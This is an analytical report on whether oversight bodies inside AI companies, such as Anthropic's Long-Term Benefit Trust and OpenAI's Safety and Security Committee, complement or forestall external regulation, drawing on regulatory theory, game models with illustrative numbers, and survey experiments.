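# Do oversight bodies inside AI companies complement or displace external regulation?

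## The bodies, the two claims and how to tell complement from displacement

An embedded oversight body is a group within a company's legal or governance structure whose task is to check management on behalf of the public or a stated mission. Two well-known examples are at developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models: the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) at Anthropic, the maker of Claude, and the Safety and Security Committee (the SSC) at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Supporters of such bodies say that insiders can see a danger and act on it long before a public agency could. Critics say that the bodies make self-governance look sufficient, delay or weaken binding law, and give way under pressure from investors or competitors. Both claims can be true, since the same body can catch real dangers and still prevent a law from being passed.

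### What counts as an embedded oversight body

Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations (PBCs), for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside stockholders' interests. When Anthropic announced the Trust in 2023, it explained why it thought the PBC form was too weak by itself. The form lets directors consider the public, but they answer to nobody if they neglect it. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and companies often pay directors in stock.

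The Trust is Anthropic's attempt to fill that gap. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of stock. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, this stock carries no economic rights but lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the board.

The SSC began in May 2024 as an advisory committee that included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). It is now a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the commercial arm. When that arm became a PBC in October 2025, OpenAI made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware (the restructuring agreements). The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists among them the committee's power to halt the release of a model.

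Several other arrangements resemble oversight bodies but have different functions. An ordinary board of directors also checks management, but on behalf of the stockholders who elect it. An internal safety team works for the managers. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews test results and recommends safeguards, but under the rules that the legal researcher Caputo examined in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024), the chief executive chose the group's members after consulting the board, and nothing protected them from removal.

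Outside auditors belong to another organisation and can inspect, warn and perhaps publish, but they cannot stop anything. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with bank supervisors, whose pay the bank does not control. Supervisors escalate in known steps from questions to warnings to orders, and can ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. These embedded assessors will work in the companies' offices, but they remain outsiders and so are not an embedded oversight body in the sense used here.

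External regulation means binding rules that a legislature or public agency makes and enforces. Unlike the arrangements above, it applies to every company within its scope, including those that would never have set up a check on themselves.

Most of these groups work with a safety framework, a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. OpenAI calls its main one the Preparedness Framework. Somebody has to decide whether the company has followed its framework, but embedded bodies are rare even among companies that publish one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' published policies and found that most had no independent oversight of safety decisions. OpenAI and the South Korean internet company Naver each scored 90% for a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety,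 and no other developer scored above 25%. The study counted the Trust separately, as an innovation outside the board.

### The supporters' claim

The case for embedded bodies starts from the premise that law adapts slowly. Anthropic argued in 2023 that AI could do very great harm to people who never deal with the company, and that the laws that restrain other industries with this problem had not yet caught up with AI. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who helped design the Trust as the company's outside counsel, give the same motive in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* and call the Trust a modest experiment.

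This claim rests on four advantages: information, speed, expertise and power to act. People inside the company can learn of test results and near misses before a product is on sale. A committee can meet within days of a warning, while a statute takes years. Supporters also say that the company can recruit people who understand the technology, and that the body can change decisions as well as comment on them. Each advantage can be checked by asking whether the body heard of an incident before outsiders did and from whom, how long it took to respond, whether its members have the time and staff to use what they know, and whether any decision came out differently because of them.

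Testimony from Helen Toner, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, backs the supporters' premise that insiders have better information. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner*, Toner (2024) told a US Senate subcommittee that discussion inside the leading AI companies had moved far from discussion in policy circles, and that without independent audits lawmakers must rely on what companies say about themselves. But she drew the opposite conclusion from the supporters, arguing that the law should require companies to disclose more. The insiders' advantage is partly a product of weak disclosure law and would shrink if that law grew stronger. A seat inside the company also does not guarantee access to the information. Toner's board dismissed Altman on the stated ground that he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

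Another argument for internal oversight does not depend on insiders being better than regulators at anything. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, treat such a board as an additional layer of defence, useful because no single safeguard is reliable. But a board can displace scrutiny inside the company as well as legislation. They warn that if other teams come to rely on the board, they may assess risks less thoroughly, and if the board can manage only a quick check, the company ends up with less scrutiny than it had before.

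### The critics' claim

Critics make three charges that often travel together and need pulling apart: legitimation, deflection and weakness under pressure.

Legitimation means that people believe somebody is in charge because a committee exists, whatever the committee can do. Schuett and colleagues use the common term "ethics washing" for principles that serve mainly as publicity. Rosenbacke and colleagues borrow an older idea from the study of organisations, that firms adopt structures that earn them respect while leaving their practices unchanged.

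Deflection is about self-regulation's effect on law. The policy organisation Fathom writes in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that self-regulation "can dampen political support for binding government regulation". Political scientists describe a company that acts voluntarily to prevent or soften a law as "preempting" it. This report uses "forestalling" instead, because in American law preemption also means federal law overriding state law. Caputo reports that OpenAI and others argued for self-regulation when they responded to SB 1047, a California bill on frontier AI, and that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 partly because of such arguments. However, OpenAI now says voluntary commitments are not enough and asks Congress for mandatory national rules. That rules out the crudest version of the charge, that companies build these bodies in order to have no law at all.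 It doesn't rule out a subtler version, because a company can favour legislation in general and still resist the specific bill being considered.

The charge of weakness is that the body will give way under pressure. Toner described the lesson of the OpenAI board as "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains how this could happen. It starts from an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that companies shed their social commitments because a bidder willing to behave worse can always offer shareholders more. The usual remedy is to take power away from shareholders, as Anthropic and OpenAI did. But these companies also depend on suppliers of computing power and on scarce engineers, many of whom hold a share in future profits. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders",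 and they can put pressure on a company without a vote by threatening to leave.

That is roughly what happened in November 2023. After the board dismissed Altman, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, its largest backer. Within days he was reinstated and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. The episode is good evidence that a board with the formal power to dismiss a chief executive may not be able to make the dismissal last if employees oppose it. It is weaker evidence about safety decisions, because an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to safety concerns (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*).

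Competitors also exert pressure. A statute would bind a company and its rivals alike, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that a company can slow only its own work, so a body that halts a release may let a rival with no such body take the lead.

In *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, the law scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) accept that such guardians may do too little, but argue that they may also do too much and so damage the mission they serve. Their example is the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose owner, Unilever, had agreed to independent directors with power to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 those directors announced that the company would not renew its Israeli licence. Unilever responded in 2022 by giving the licensee everything it needed to sell there permanently. One case does not establish a pattern, but it does mean that an embedded body could leave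 its mission worse off than if the body did not exist.

The three charges also depend on one another. A body that everybody knows is weak gives lawmakers no reason to hold back from regulating. A weak body can therefore deflect law only if somebody overrates it, and legitimation causes that mistake. A strong body might also deflect law because lawmakers correctly see less need for regulation, but that displacement would be much less worrying.

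### Adding up the effect

An embedded body complements law when it adds protection beyond what the law provides or makes the law work better. It displaces law when its existence delays law, weakens it or reduces its enforcement. Both definitions are counterfactual, because they compare the actual world with an otherwise identical one that lacks the body, which nobody can observe. A company may set up a committee in the same year that a bill fails without either event causing the other.

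The net effect is then a sum:

net effect = protection the body adds + change in legal protection the body causes

Suppose that without the body the law would provide 40 units of protection. The units are invented, and only the comparison between rows matters.

| Case | Law without the body | Law with the body | Body adds | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body leaves law unchanged | 40 | 40 | 10 | +10 |
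| Body costs 25 in law | 40 | 15 | 10 | −15 |
| Body helps law work better | 40 | 45 | 10 | +15 |
| Body costs 25 in law and needed that law | 40 | 15 | 2 | −23 |

The bodies in the first and second rows do equal good inside the company, so someone who studied only their minutes would rate them the same.

The body may make a statute less likely without ruling it out. If the statute would be worth 50 and the body lowers its chance of passing by 10 percentage points, the expected loss is 5, so a body that adds 10 is still worth having. At 20 points, the expected loss is 10, which cancels the gain. The body may also delay a law. If a law worth 25 a year arrives one year late, a body that adds 10 every year leaves a net loss of 15 after the first year and 5 after the second, then a net gain of 5 after the third. Those later gains make up for the delay only if the harm can still be remedied when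 the law arrives, and critics of frontier AI worry most about harms that cannot be undone.

Coverage also matters, because an oversight body adds protection at only one company, whereas a law would cover them all. Suppose five developers are equally risky and a law would have added 10 units of protection at each. If one company's body adds 10 units but prevents the law from passing, the public is left with 40 fewer units of protection than the law would have provided.

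The last row of the table shows a third possibility, that the body works only when law backs it. OpenAI's SSC comes closest to this. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) requires OpenAI's nonprofit to give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority and sends disputes to a San Francisco court. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, told Delaware Public Media (2025) that she and her California counterpart would sue if they had to. The law involved is mostly charity law, which helps keep the committee in existence but sets no standard for how safe a model must be. If a body that depends on law in this way weakened that law, it would also become less effective.

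### Five questions about independence

How much a body adds depends heavily on its independence from the people it checks. Five questions bring out most of what matters.

- Who appoints its members? Anthropic chose the first trustees, who choose their successors.
- Who pays for it? Caputo's model is the US Federal Reserve, which lives on interest from its own securities and need not ask politicians for money.
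- Who can dismiss its members? Federal Reserve governors serve 14-year terms and a president can remove them only for cause. Anthropic's trustees serve for one year at a time.
- Who sees the information? A committee that learns of dangers only from managers knows what managers tell it.
- Who can overrule it? Fried and Reiter describe a "kill switch" that lets a large enough majority of Anthropic's stockholders end the Trust.

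Good answers to all five questions don't show whether a body uses its power. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the OpenAI nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of the restructuring, the SSC's chair has since testified that two formal requests were made to delay a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a power to stop that nobody has used or tested "a claim, not a fact", and would want to know the dates of these requests and the reasons for them.

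### Which evidence bears on which part

The record of the Trust and the SSC is the most direct evidence on information, speed, expertise and power to act, and on whether the bodies withstand pressure from investors and rivals. It cannot settle the question of deflection, which takes place in legislatures. The natural source for that is the legislative record, including the dates of bills, the amendments, and any statements citing these bodies as a reason to hold back on regulation. Such statements would not prove deflection, because a lawmaker who cited the bodies might have voted the same way without them.

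Researchers can avoid that difficulty by randomly assigning people to hear about voluntary oversight and then asking how much legal regulation they want. These experiments test legitimation well, but they test only the first step of deflection, because a change in opinion may not change a vote. Researchers use formal theory to study the choices of companies and lawmakers in deflection, including when a company gains from moving first and when a lawmaker should accept its offer. This work can show the conditions for an effect and its direction, but not its size.

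Other industries have had decades to show results. Statistical studies can estimate how much protection self-regulatory schemes add by comparing companies that joined with companies that stayed out, provided the joiners were not already safer. Case histories trace events from the founding of a body, through the pressure on it, to whether a law followed. Only case histories cover every part of both claims at once, but each describes one sequence of events in an industry other than AI.

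## Theory of when company-made oversight forestalls law and when it supports it

Legal scholars who write about self-regulation mostly assume that a regulator already exists and must decide how much to leave to companies. A company's own oversight body can then take over part of the regulator's work. Economists more often assume that no law exists yet and that somebody must pay to campaign for one. In that case, the company's oversight body can remove the reason to campaign.

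### Self-regulation with the state behind it

In *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) reject the choice between free markets and government control. They argue that every industry has some of each, and that good policy depends on how the two affect one another.

Ayres and Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* describes a regulator's sanctions as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the base with persuasion. If that fails, it moves up to a warning letter, then civil penalties, then criminal prosecution, then suspending the company's licence and finally revoking it. Few cases get near the top. A similar pyramid applies to a whole industry. The government starts by letting companies regulate themselves. If they do it badly, it moves to "enforced self-regulation", then to detailed rules with discretionary punishment, and finally to detailed rules with automatic punishment.

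The central claim is that gentle measures work because the regulator can escalate to severe ones. A company that expects no escalation benefits from stalling, which postpones the cost of complying and may win concessions. Intermediate penalties matter too, because an agency that can only close a business can't credibly threaten to do so over a small breach. The evidence for this was thin in 1992. A study of 96 Australian regulators had found that some, including the central bank and the broadcasting tribunal, had enormous powers they hardly ever used, but the data could not show whether those agencies got better results than others.

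An embedded oversight body sits at the base of the pyramid, so on this theory its value depends on what the government can do when the body fails. A company that sets up such a body and then helps defeat a statute removes part of what would have made the body work.

Braithwaite (1982) had worked out the middle step ten years earlier in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, starting from the fact that governments never employ enough inspectors, while companies' own inspectors are often better placed to find trouble. At one Australian drug plant, three inspectors from the American parent company arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for over a week, while the health department sent one person for one day a year, with notice. A quality manager at another site slipped understrength samples into the laboratory's work to see whether staff would report them, which no government inspector had the legal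 power to do. But companies that are better able to police themselves are not necessarily more willing to do so. Voluntary programmes stop violations that lose the company money or make no financial difference, and a few profitable ones to keep staff committed. Management commonly ignores recommendations that would cost more.

Enforced self-regulation is meant to use insiders' ability while making up for their lack of will. The law requires each company to write rules suited to its operations. After public groups have commented, an agency approves the rules or sends them back, and it may not accept anything below a minimum set by the legislature. Breaking the approved rules is an offence. The company also pays for an independent inspection group, and government inspectors spend most of their time auditing that group instead of inspecting the factory floor. If management overrules the group,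 its director must tell the agency, and failing to do so is a crime.

Parts of the scheme already existed. American coal companies wrote their own plans for supporting mine roofs, and the government approved them. After a roof fall killed a miner, an official of the Vanhoose Coal Company went to prison for 60 days for not following the approved plan. Drug-testing laboratories had to have internal quality units. As with any embedded body, these units would stop writing frank reports if regulators could read them, so the US Food and Drug Administration agreed not to ask for the reports routinely. Ayres and Braithwaite would keep such reports confidential only as long as management follows the internal group's advice, and would let the agency see the dispute once management refuses.

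They concede that no rule can fully protect the inspection group, because executives who cannot dismiss its staff can still cut their travel, reshuffle them or give them bad offices. They also see the opposite danger, that a director with the power to report the company could push it further than the rules were meant to allow. Fried and Reiter drew a similar warning from Ben & Jerry's.

### Bringing in a third party

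Cooperation grows when the same regulators and company staff deal with each other repeatedly, but so do bribery and "capture", in which the regulator comes to serve the industry. Rotating the inspectors limits the corruption but destroys the trust between regulators and companies.

Ayres and Braithwaite's remedy is tripartism, which makes a public interest group a full third party in the relationship between regulator and company. The group gets all the information the regulator has, takes part when the regulator and the company negotiate a deal, and has the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute. Workplace safety is their clearest case. An elected union representative accompanies the inspector, attends the closing meeting, gets a copy of the report and can pursue the case if the inspector wrongly drops it. Most Australian states had adopted something like this by the time Ayres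 and Braithwaite wrote.

The company may capture the third party as well. Adding a guardian to watch each guardian would never end, so they propose making the role contestable, with rival groups competing for the seat and members able to replace a representative who has become too lenient. In *Responsive regulation*, a later summary of the theory, Braithwaite makes the stronger claim that without some third party "regulation will be captured and corrupted by money power".

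### What a company-appointed body lacks

By these standards, a company-appointed body can do well on independence from managers. Anthropic's trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors, whereas Braithwaite's inspectors would be employees. But a trust or a board committee is further from the laboratory and depends more on information from staff than the inspectors in the drug plants, who could question anyone and count the animals in the store.

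The body does much worse on everything that involves the state. A company that voluntarily creates such a body also writes the rules the body applies, and no agency has to approve them. Unless a statute provides otherwise, breaking those rules is not illegal, and the body's members have no duty to tell a regulator when management rejects their advice. OpenAI's restructuring agreements partly address this by requiring the company to warn the California Attorney General before it materially changes the SSC's authority. Braithwaite's rule would also reveal each time management refused to follow the committee.

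These arrangements are even further from tripartism. Only stockholders can sue the directors of a PBC, so a public interest group has no standing. The embedded assessors whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would receive information, but access alone would not let them vote on a release or go to court. The Trust is not contestable either, because the trustees pick their successors. This protects them from managers, but also from the public, since critics who think them too lenient cannot run against them.

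These bodies may still be useful, but *Responsive Regulation* supports them less than its case for self-regulation might suggest, because Ayres and Braithwaite favour self-regulation that a government has approved, audits and can replace.

### Forestalling as a game

The standard economic model of forestalling comes from *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000). In the model, campaigning for a law takes money and effort, so companies can prevent a public campaign by adopting voluntary restraints weaker than the law would have required.

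In an earlier working paper, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998) set out the game in terms of pollution. The players are a number of identical companies and a larger number of identical consumers, who dislike both pollution and high prices. The government has no aims of its own and simply converts lobbying pressure into a rule. Play has three stages:

1. The companies choose how far to cut pollution voluntarily, and they cannot go back on it.
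2. Consumers observe the cut and decide whether to organise. If they do, they pay a fixed cost, both sides lobby, and the result settles how much more the law demands.
3. The companies produce and sell their goods.

Let V be the voluntary cut and f the fixed cost of organising. Consumers get U(V) if they accept the cut and stay at home. If they fight for more, they get W(V) after paying for their lobbying, and must still pay f. They stay at home when

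U(V) ≥ W(V) − f

The companies find the smallest V that satisfies this condition and offer it if it costs them less than a political fight would. When organising is very expensive, the companies don't need to offer anything, because consumers wouldn't organise anyway. As the cost of organising falls, the threat of a campaign grows and the companies offer more. If that cost falls far enough, preventing a campaign may become so expensive that the companies offer nothing and risk legislation instead.

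Companies can forestall a law in more circumstances when they act together than when they act separately, because each would like the others to make the cuts while it benefits from the reduced political pressure. Companies acting separately can still succeed, because each may see that its own cut decides whether consumers organise.

The most surprising result is that when companies forestall a law, both they and consumers end up better off than if the companies had done nothing and the two sides had lobbied over the law. Voluntary cuts in pollution make consumers less eager to lobby and companies more determined to resist, so a law passed after them adds less. But this reduction is smaller than the voluntary cuts themselves, so total pollution control after lobbying is higher than it would otherwise have been. Consumers would therefore gain more from lobbying than before, and if they still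 choose not to lobby, they must be doing at least as well without it. The proof requires that neither side's lobbying changes the effect of the other's very much.

"Better off" here means better off than after a costly fight. Maxwell and colleagues also show that the fight produces a weaker rule than would be best for society, and that voluntary cuts may be even further from the best level.

They tested part of the model on 17 toxic chemicals that American law did not restrict. Total releases fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992, and states with more conservation group members per person had lower releases for each dollar of goods shipped. This fits the idea that companies act when they fear regulation, but it does not show that their action prevented regulation, which is what critics of AI oversight bodies care about.

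### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers and simplifies the model to a single choice. A statute would be worth 100 to the public. Campaigning for it costs 20 and succeeds half the time. Without an oversight body, the public expects to gain 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 from a campaign, so it campaigns.

Now a company sets up a body worth v. If the statute passes, the public has 100 in total whether or not the body exists. If the campaign fails, the public still has the body. Campaigning then yields

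0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × v − 20 = 30 + 0.5v

and staying at home yields v. The two are equal when v is 60. A body worth 60 leaves the public indifferent to campaigning, and if we suppose that an indifferent public stays at home, the company has forestalled the law. The public has 60, twice what it could expect without the body.

All of this assumes that the public knows what the body is worth. Suppose it looks worth 60 but is really worth 10. The public does not campaign and gets 10, when a campaign would have yielded 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 − 20 = 35.

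| Body | Looks worth | Is worth | Public's choice | Public gets | Other choice would yield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | Campaigns | 30 | 0 |
| Sound | 60 | 60 | Stays at home | 60 | 60 |
| Hollow | 60 | 10 | Stays at home | 10 | 35 |
| Sound but distrusted | 10 | 80 | Campaigns | 70 | 80 |

The last row shows the opposite mistake. The oversight body is very good, but nobody believes in it, so the public campaigns when it would have been better off not doing so.

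The company's incentives make the hollow body more worrying. Suppose each unit of protection costs the industry one unit. Fighting the statute costs it 50 on average, plus lobbying, so it will pay 60 for a sound body only if it would otherwise have spent more than 10 on lobbying. A hollow body that costs 10 is cheaper than fighting even if lobbying is free, so the industry does better to choose the hollow body when outsiders cannot tell the two apart.

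Supporters and critics of embedded bodies can accept all of these calculations and still disagree about whether forestalling a law is a fair bargain, because that depends on whether outsiders can observe a body's real quality. If they can't, the public may end up with less than a campaign for the law would have won.

### When delay is the cost

Maxwell and colleagues' game runs through its three stages once, in a fixed order, so nobody can gain by waiting. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad (2017) built a dynamic model in which companies can regulate themselves, activists can boycott them and a regulator can step in, and any of them may gain by waiting. They find that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. If the company acts first, the regulator need not write and enforce a rule. That possibility also gives the regulator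 a reason to wait, which leaves the public unprotected in the meantime.

When no regulator is active, companies regulate themselves to prevent or end a boycott, and the combination of activism and self-regulation helps activists and hurts companies. When a regulator is active, companies regulate themselves to forestall public rules, and the combination helps companies and hurts activists. Maxwell and colleagues' favorable result for consumers therefore does not automatically apply to a country whose government is ready to act.

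*When Firms Self-Regulate*, a working paper that models a game between one company and one regulator, concludes that voluntary action by the company improves welfare if the regulator can only impose mandatory rules, but reduces it if the regulator opts for a voluntary agreement with the company. This is a reason for caution when governments respond to a company's voluntary measures by negotiating more of them. The finding applies less clearly to OpenAI's restructuring agreements, because OpenAI negotiated them but the attorneys general can enforce them.

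### How well the models fit AI

The small number of frontier developers should make it easier to forestall law, since a few companies can agree on a common standard more readily than a few hundred. But they have not agreed on one for oversight bodies, and most developers have no such body. The model's free-riding result would predict roughly this pattern if the main purpose of these bodies were to head off law, because the company with the body pays for it while all its rivals benefit from the reduced pressure for regulation.

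An oversight body at only one company shouldn't do much to forestall law anyway. Suppose the statute in the example protects the public from five equally risky developers and is worth 20 at each. A body that provides 60% of that protection at one company is worth 12 to the public, far less than the 60 needed to keep the public from campaigning. A public that understood this would campaign, and expect 36. If one or two bodies weaken demand for a law covering all developers, people must be crediting the whole industry with what a few companies have done. This may be uncommon, since Malhotra (2019) reports that in survey experiments the share of companies taking part mattered more than how much each did.

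The model also assumes that companies are identical, so it omits the competitive disadvantage that a developer with a strong oversight body may face against rivals without one. That disadvantage should make effective bodies rarer and give companies more reason to create bodies for show, which don't slow them down.

Fast change undermines the assumption that voluntary restraint is binding. Maxwell and colleagues were thinking of things like cleaner machinery, which a company cannot easily undo. An AI developer can rewrite its safety framework, and a body that suited last year's models may be too small or too slow for next year's. If a body's worth falls from 60 to 30 after the campaigners have disbanded, they must organise again. Fast change also makes Egorov and Harstad's delays more dangerous, because more can go wrong in a year of waiting. But fast change is also the best argument for letting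 companies write the detailed rules. Ayres and Braithwaite warned that regulations written in 1992 would tend to freeze safety techniques at that year's level, whereas a company could revise its own approved rules as soon as somebody found a new danger.

The most serious difference is that the harm from AI is uncertain. The American government published data on toxic releases, so campaigners could check what companies had achieved. The worst harms that critics fear from AI are rare or have never happened, so outsiders can learn little about the quality of the safeguards from a period without them. If a sound oversight body cut the yearly chance of a disaster from 2% to 1%, the chance of ten years without one would rise only from about 82% to about 90%. The public would probably see an uneventful decade either way, so it would have to judge the body by how it works, and most of that happens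 in private.

### What a visible body can teach lawmakers

Part of the case for displacement comes from the economic models' assumptions. In Maxwell and colleagues' game, voluntary action affects how hard each side lobbies, but nobody learns anything from it. In practice, lawmakers often don't know what to require, what it would cost or whether it would work, and a company that has already tried a measure can tell them.

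Company-made oversight most clearly supports law when it shows that companies can afford to meet a standard. The Regulatory Review's *Two Cheers for Industry Self-Governance* (2014) observes that political debate can rarely settle whether a standard is unaffordable, but that seeing some companies already follow it should remove most of the doubt. Ayres and Braithwaite expected regulators to learn from the rules companies wrote for themselves, and Braithwaite's later summary describes industry leaders who raise standards and then pull the laggards up. Laws requiring AI developers to publish safety frameworks fit this pattern, since some developers were already publishing them voluntarily.

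The result of the worked example can reverse if lawmakers learn from the oversight body. Suppose the sound body worth 60 shows them that its methods are practical, and this raises a campaign's chance of success from 50% to 80%. Campaigning now yields 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 60 − 20 = 72, compared with 60 for not campaigning, so the public campaigns and the body has made a law more likely.

The company's own interest may also change. In the pollution model, companies that have already made cuts resist further ones harder, because each extra cut costs more. But a law that only requires every developer to do what one of them already does costs that developer little and imposes the same expense on its rivals, so the developer has reason to support it. It has no such reason to support a law that requires more. Lawmakers who model a law on the developer's practice may also copy its weaknesses.

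How much lawmakers learn from a company's oversight committee depends on how much of its work they can see. They can learn how to set up a committee from a published charter, but to find out whether one can stop a dangerous release, they would need to know when it tried, what evidence it had and whether management gave way.

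## Experiments on whether voluntary oversight weakens demand for law

Economists who model forestalling assume that people push less hard for a law once companies have restrained themselves. Survey experiments can test that assumption. Most of them concern the environment, where companies have long run voluntary programmes.

### Modest programmes that everybody joins

For *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials. These groups match the stages of making a law, in which activists organise a campaign, voters back it and officials respond. The conservation society Audubon helped the researchers reach the activists.

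Fairly modest voluntary programmes made voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek much stricter government rules. This was true even of the activists and officials, who might have been expected to recognise how modest the programmes were because they know more about the subject than most voters do.

The effect depended on how many companies took part. In an earlier version of the paper, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) reported that it appeared "only when nearly all companies within an industry joined". In the published abstract, they report only that it was strongest when all of them joined. An oversight body at one or two AI developers should not reduce demand for law at all if the effect needs nearly full participation, but it could still have a smaller effect if full participation merely makes the effect strongest.

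This is probably because a law's main advantage is that it binds everybody, and a voluntary programme that everybody has joined seems to do the same. This gives an industry a bad incentive, because a shallow promise from every company takes less effort than a demanding promise from a few and protects the industry from regulation much better.

### When company action raises support for law

In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) tested two competing hypotheses in a pair of studies. A company's change of practice, such as a move to sustainable forestry or cage-free eggs, might lower support for legislation because the private sector seems to be handling the problem, or raise it because the announcement prompts people to see an issue that needs regulating. They concluded that an announcement can increase support for legislation, although the effect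 varied with people's political orientation.

That finding seems to contradict Malhotra and colleagues, possibly because the two teams asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about legislation that would require the practice the company had just adopted, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than the voluntary programme. Dana and Nadler report that the latter experiments covered six environmental issues and that one of the rules was a ban on all plastic packaging for food and drink. People may well take a company's conduct both as proof that everyone could do the same and as a reason not to ask for more. As far as the published work shows, nobody has tested both kinds of law in the same experiment, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

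If it is right, news about the Trust could raise support for a law requiring every developer to set up a similar body, and lower support for a law requiring developers to get a licence. A researcher who asked only about "regulation" would miss this difference.

### Credibility, and what happens when critics attack it

Most of the later evidence comes from Switzerland. Kolcava, Rudolph and Bernauer (2020), in *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad*, surveyed 1,564 people about the conduct of Swiss companies abroad, shortly before a national referendum on the issue. About 60% initially supported state intervention. Support fell when respondents were told about self-regulation, but it fell substantially only when the initiatives were credible.

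In *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation* (Kolcava, 2022), a follow-up paper, the reasoning appears as a small model:

R = R(P(L), M(L))

In this model, a person's demand for further law falls as they come to think companies already regulate themselves more, because they expect additional law to do less good and going one step further to cost more. Their view of how much companies self-regulate depends on how much companies appear to do and whether the person believes them. Most people cannot check, so they probably use a rule of thumb, such as whether protecting the environment would also be good for the company's profits.

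Much of the design of an embedded oversight body addresses that doubt. Anthropic's trustees, for example, have no financial stake in the company, which is a good reason to trust their judgment and also makes them look trustworthy. The features that make a body more independent could therefore also make it better at reducing demand for law, which matters most if the body turns out to be ineffective.

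In late 2019, Kolcava came close to testing whether exposing an ineffective oversight body would restore public demand for law. The experiment involved 2,112 Swiss adults, some of whom read about plastic waste from shops and others about emissions from imported cars. Within each topic, one group read a neutral text about parliamentary procedure. Another read that the companies were environmental pioneers and promised substantial results soon. The last group read the same claims, followed by a mock magazine article accusing the companies of greenwashing (exaggerating what they did for the environment).

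Compared with the neutral text, the accusation lowered people's rating of the companies' voluntary measures by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale. It had very little effect on their views on law. Their support for making companies report publicly on their efforts was 0.16 points higher than among people who had read only the companies' claims, a difference that could easily be chance. Support for a law that would drastically cut the products did not change significantly.

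This result may discourage critics of AI oversight bodies, since it suggests that a campaign exposing a body as weak would damage the company's reputation without reviving demand for a statute. But it also counts against their main charge, because if people can lose a lot of faith in voluntary measures and barely change their minds about law, gaining some faith in an oversight body may not change their minds much either. Alternatively, Kolcava suggests that support for regulation in the plastic case was already too high to rise much.

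Responses also differed by political leaning, which the averages don't show. People on the left, and those who cared most about the environment, became less supportive of government intervention when they read the companies' claims. People on the right became more supportive of regulation, but the change was not statistically significant. Kolcava suggests that they may see law as a minimum standard that follows what companies have already done. This comparison is weaker evidence than the main experiment because researchers cannot randomly assign political views.

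A survey of 1,677 Swiss adults by Kolcava and Bernauer (2021), in *Greening the Economy through Voluntary Private Sector Initiatives or Government Regulation?*, points to one source of such differences. Respondents who thought that companies and government generally help each other solve environmental problems were more favourable to self-regulation. Those who thought that each gets in the other's way wanted either companies or the state to do the job. The survey had no experimental treatment, so it cannot show that the belief caused the preference, but it suggests that voters could disagree about whether the same oversight body complements regulation or substitutes for it.

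However, people may not insist on choosing between voluntary schemes and regulation. According to NRP 73 (2021), the Swiss research programme that funded the team, citizens were willing to give policymakers substantial powers over voluntary schemes, including public reporting and early triggers for regulation. This resembles the arrangement Ayres and Braithwaite recommend, in which companies regulate themselves first and the state is ready to take over.

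### The closest evidence on AI

Nobody appears to have run an experiment on whether the Trust, the SSC or any similar body at an AI company weakens demand for law. The closest is a study of regulatory preferences in seven countries by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they showed 14,239 people pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or technology companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international. Respondents picked one proposal from each pair and rated both.

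Respondents chose safety over innovation by 12 percentage points. Their preference for government over company authority was only about a quarter as large. Respondents in the United States, Britain, Germany and China preferred government, but Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. For AI in the workplace, respondents overall had no clear preference between government and company authority. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of the rating scale.

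The public therefore seems to care more that AI is regulated than who regulates it, which leaves some room for companies to offer their own oversight in place of law. But the study did not test whether they would succeed. It presented government and company authority as alternatives, so participants could not choose a company body backed by statute. It also did not ask participants how much law they wanted after reading about a real oversight body.

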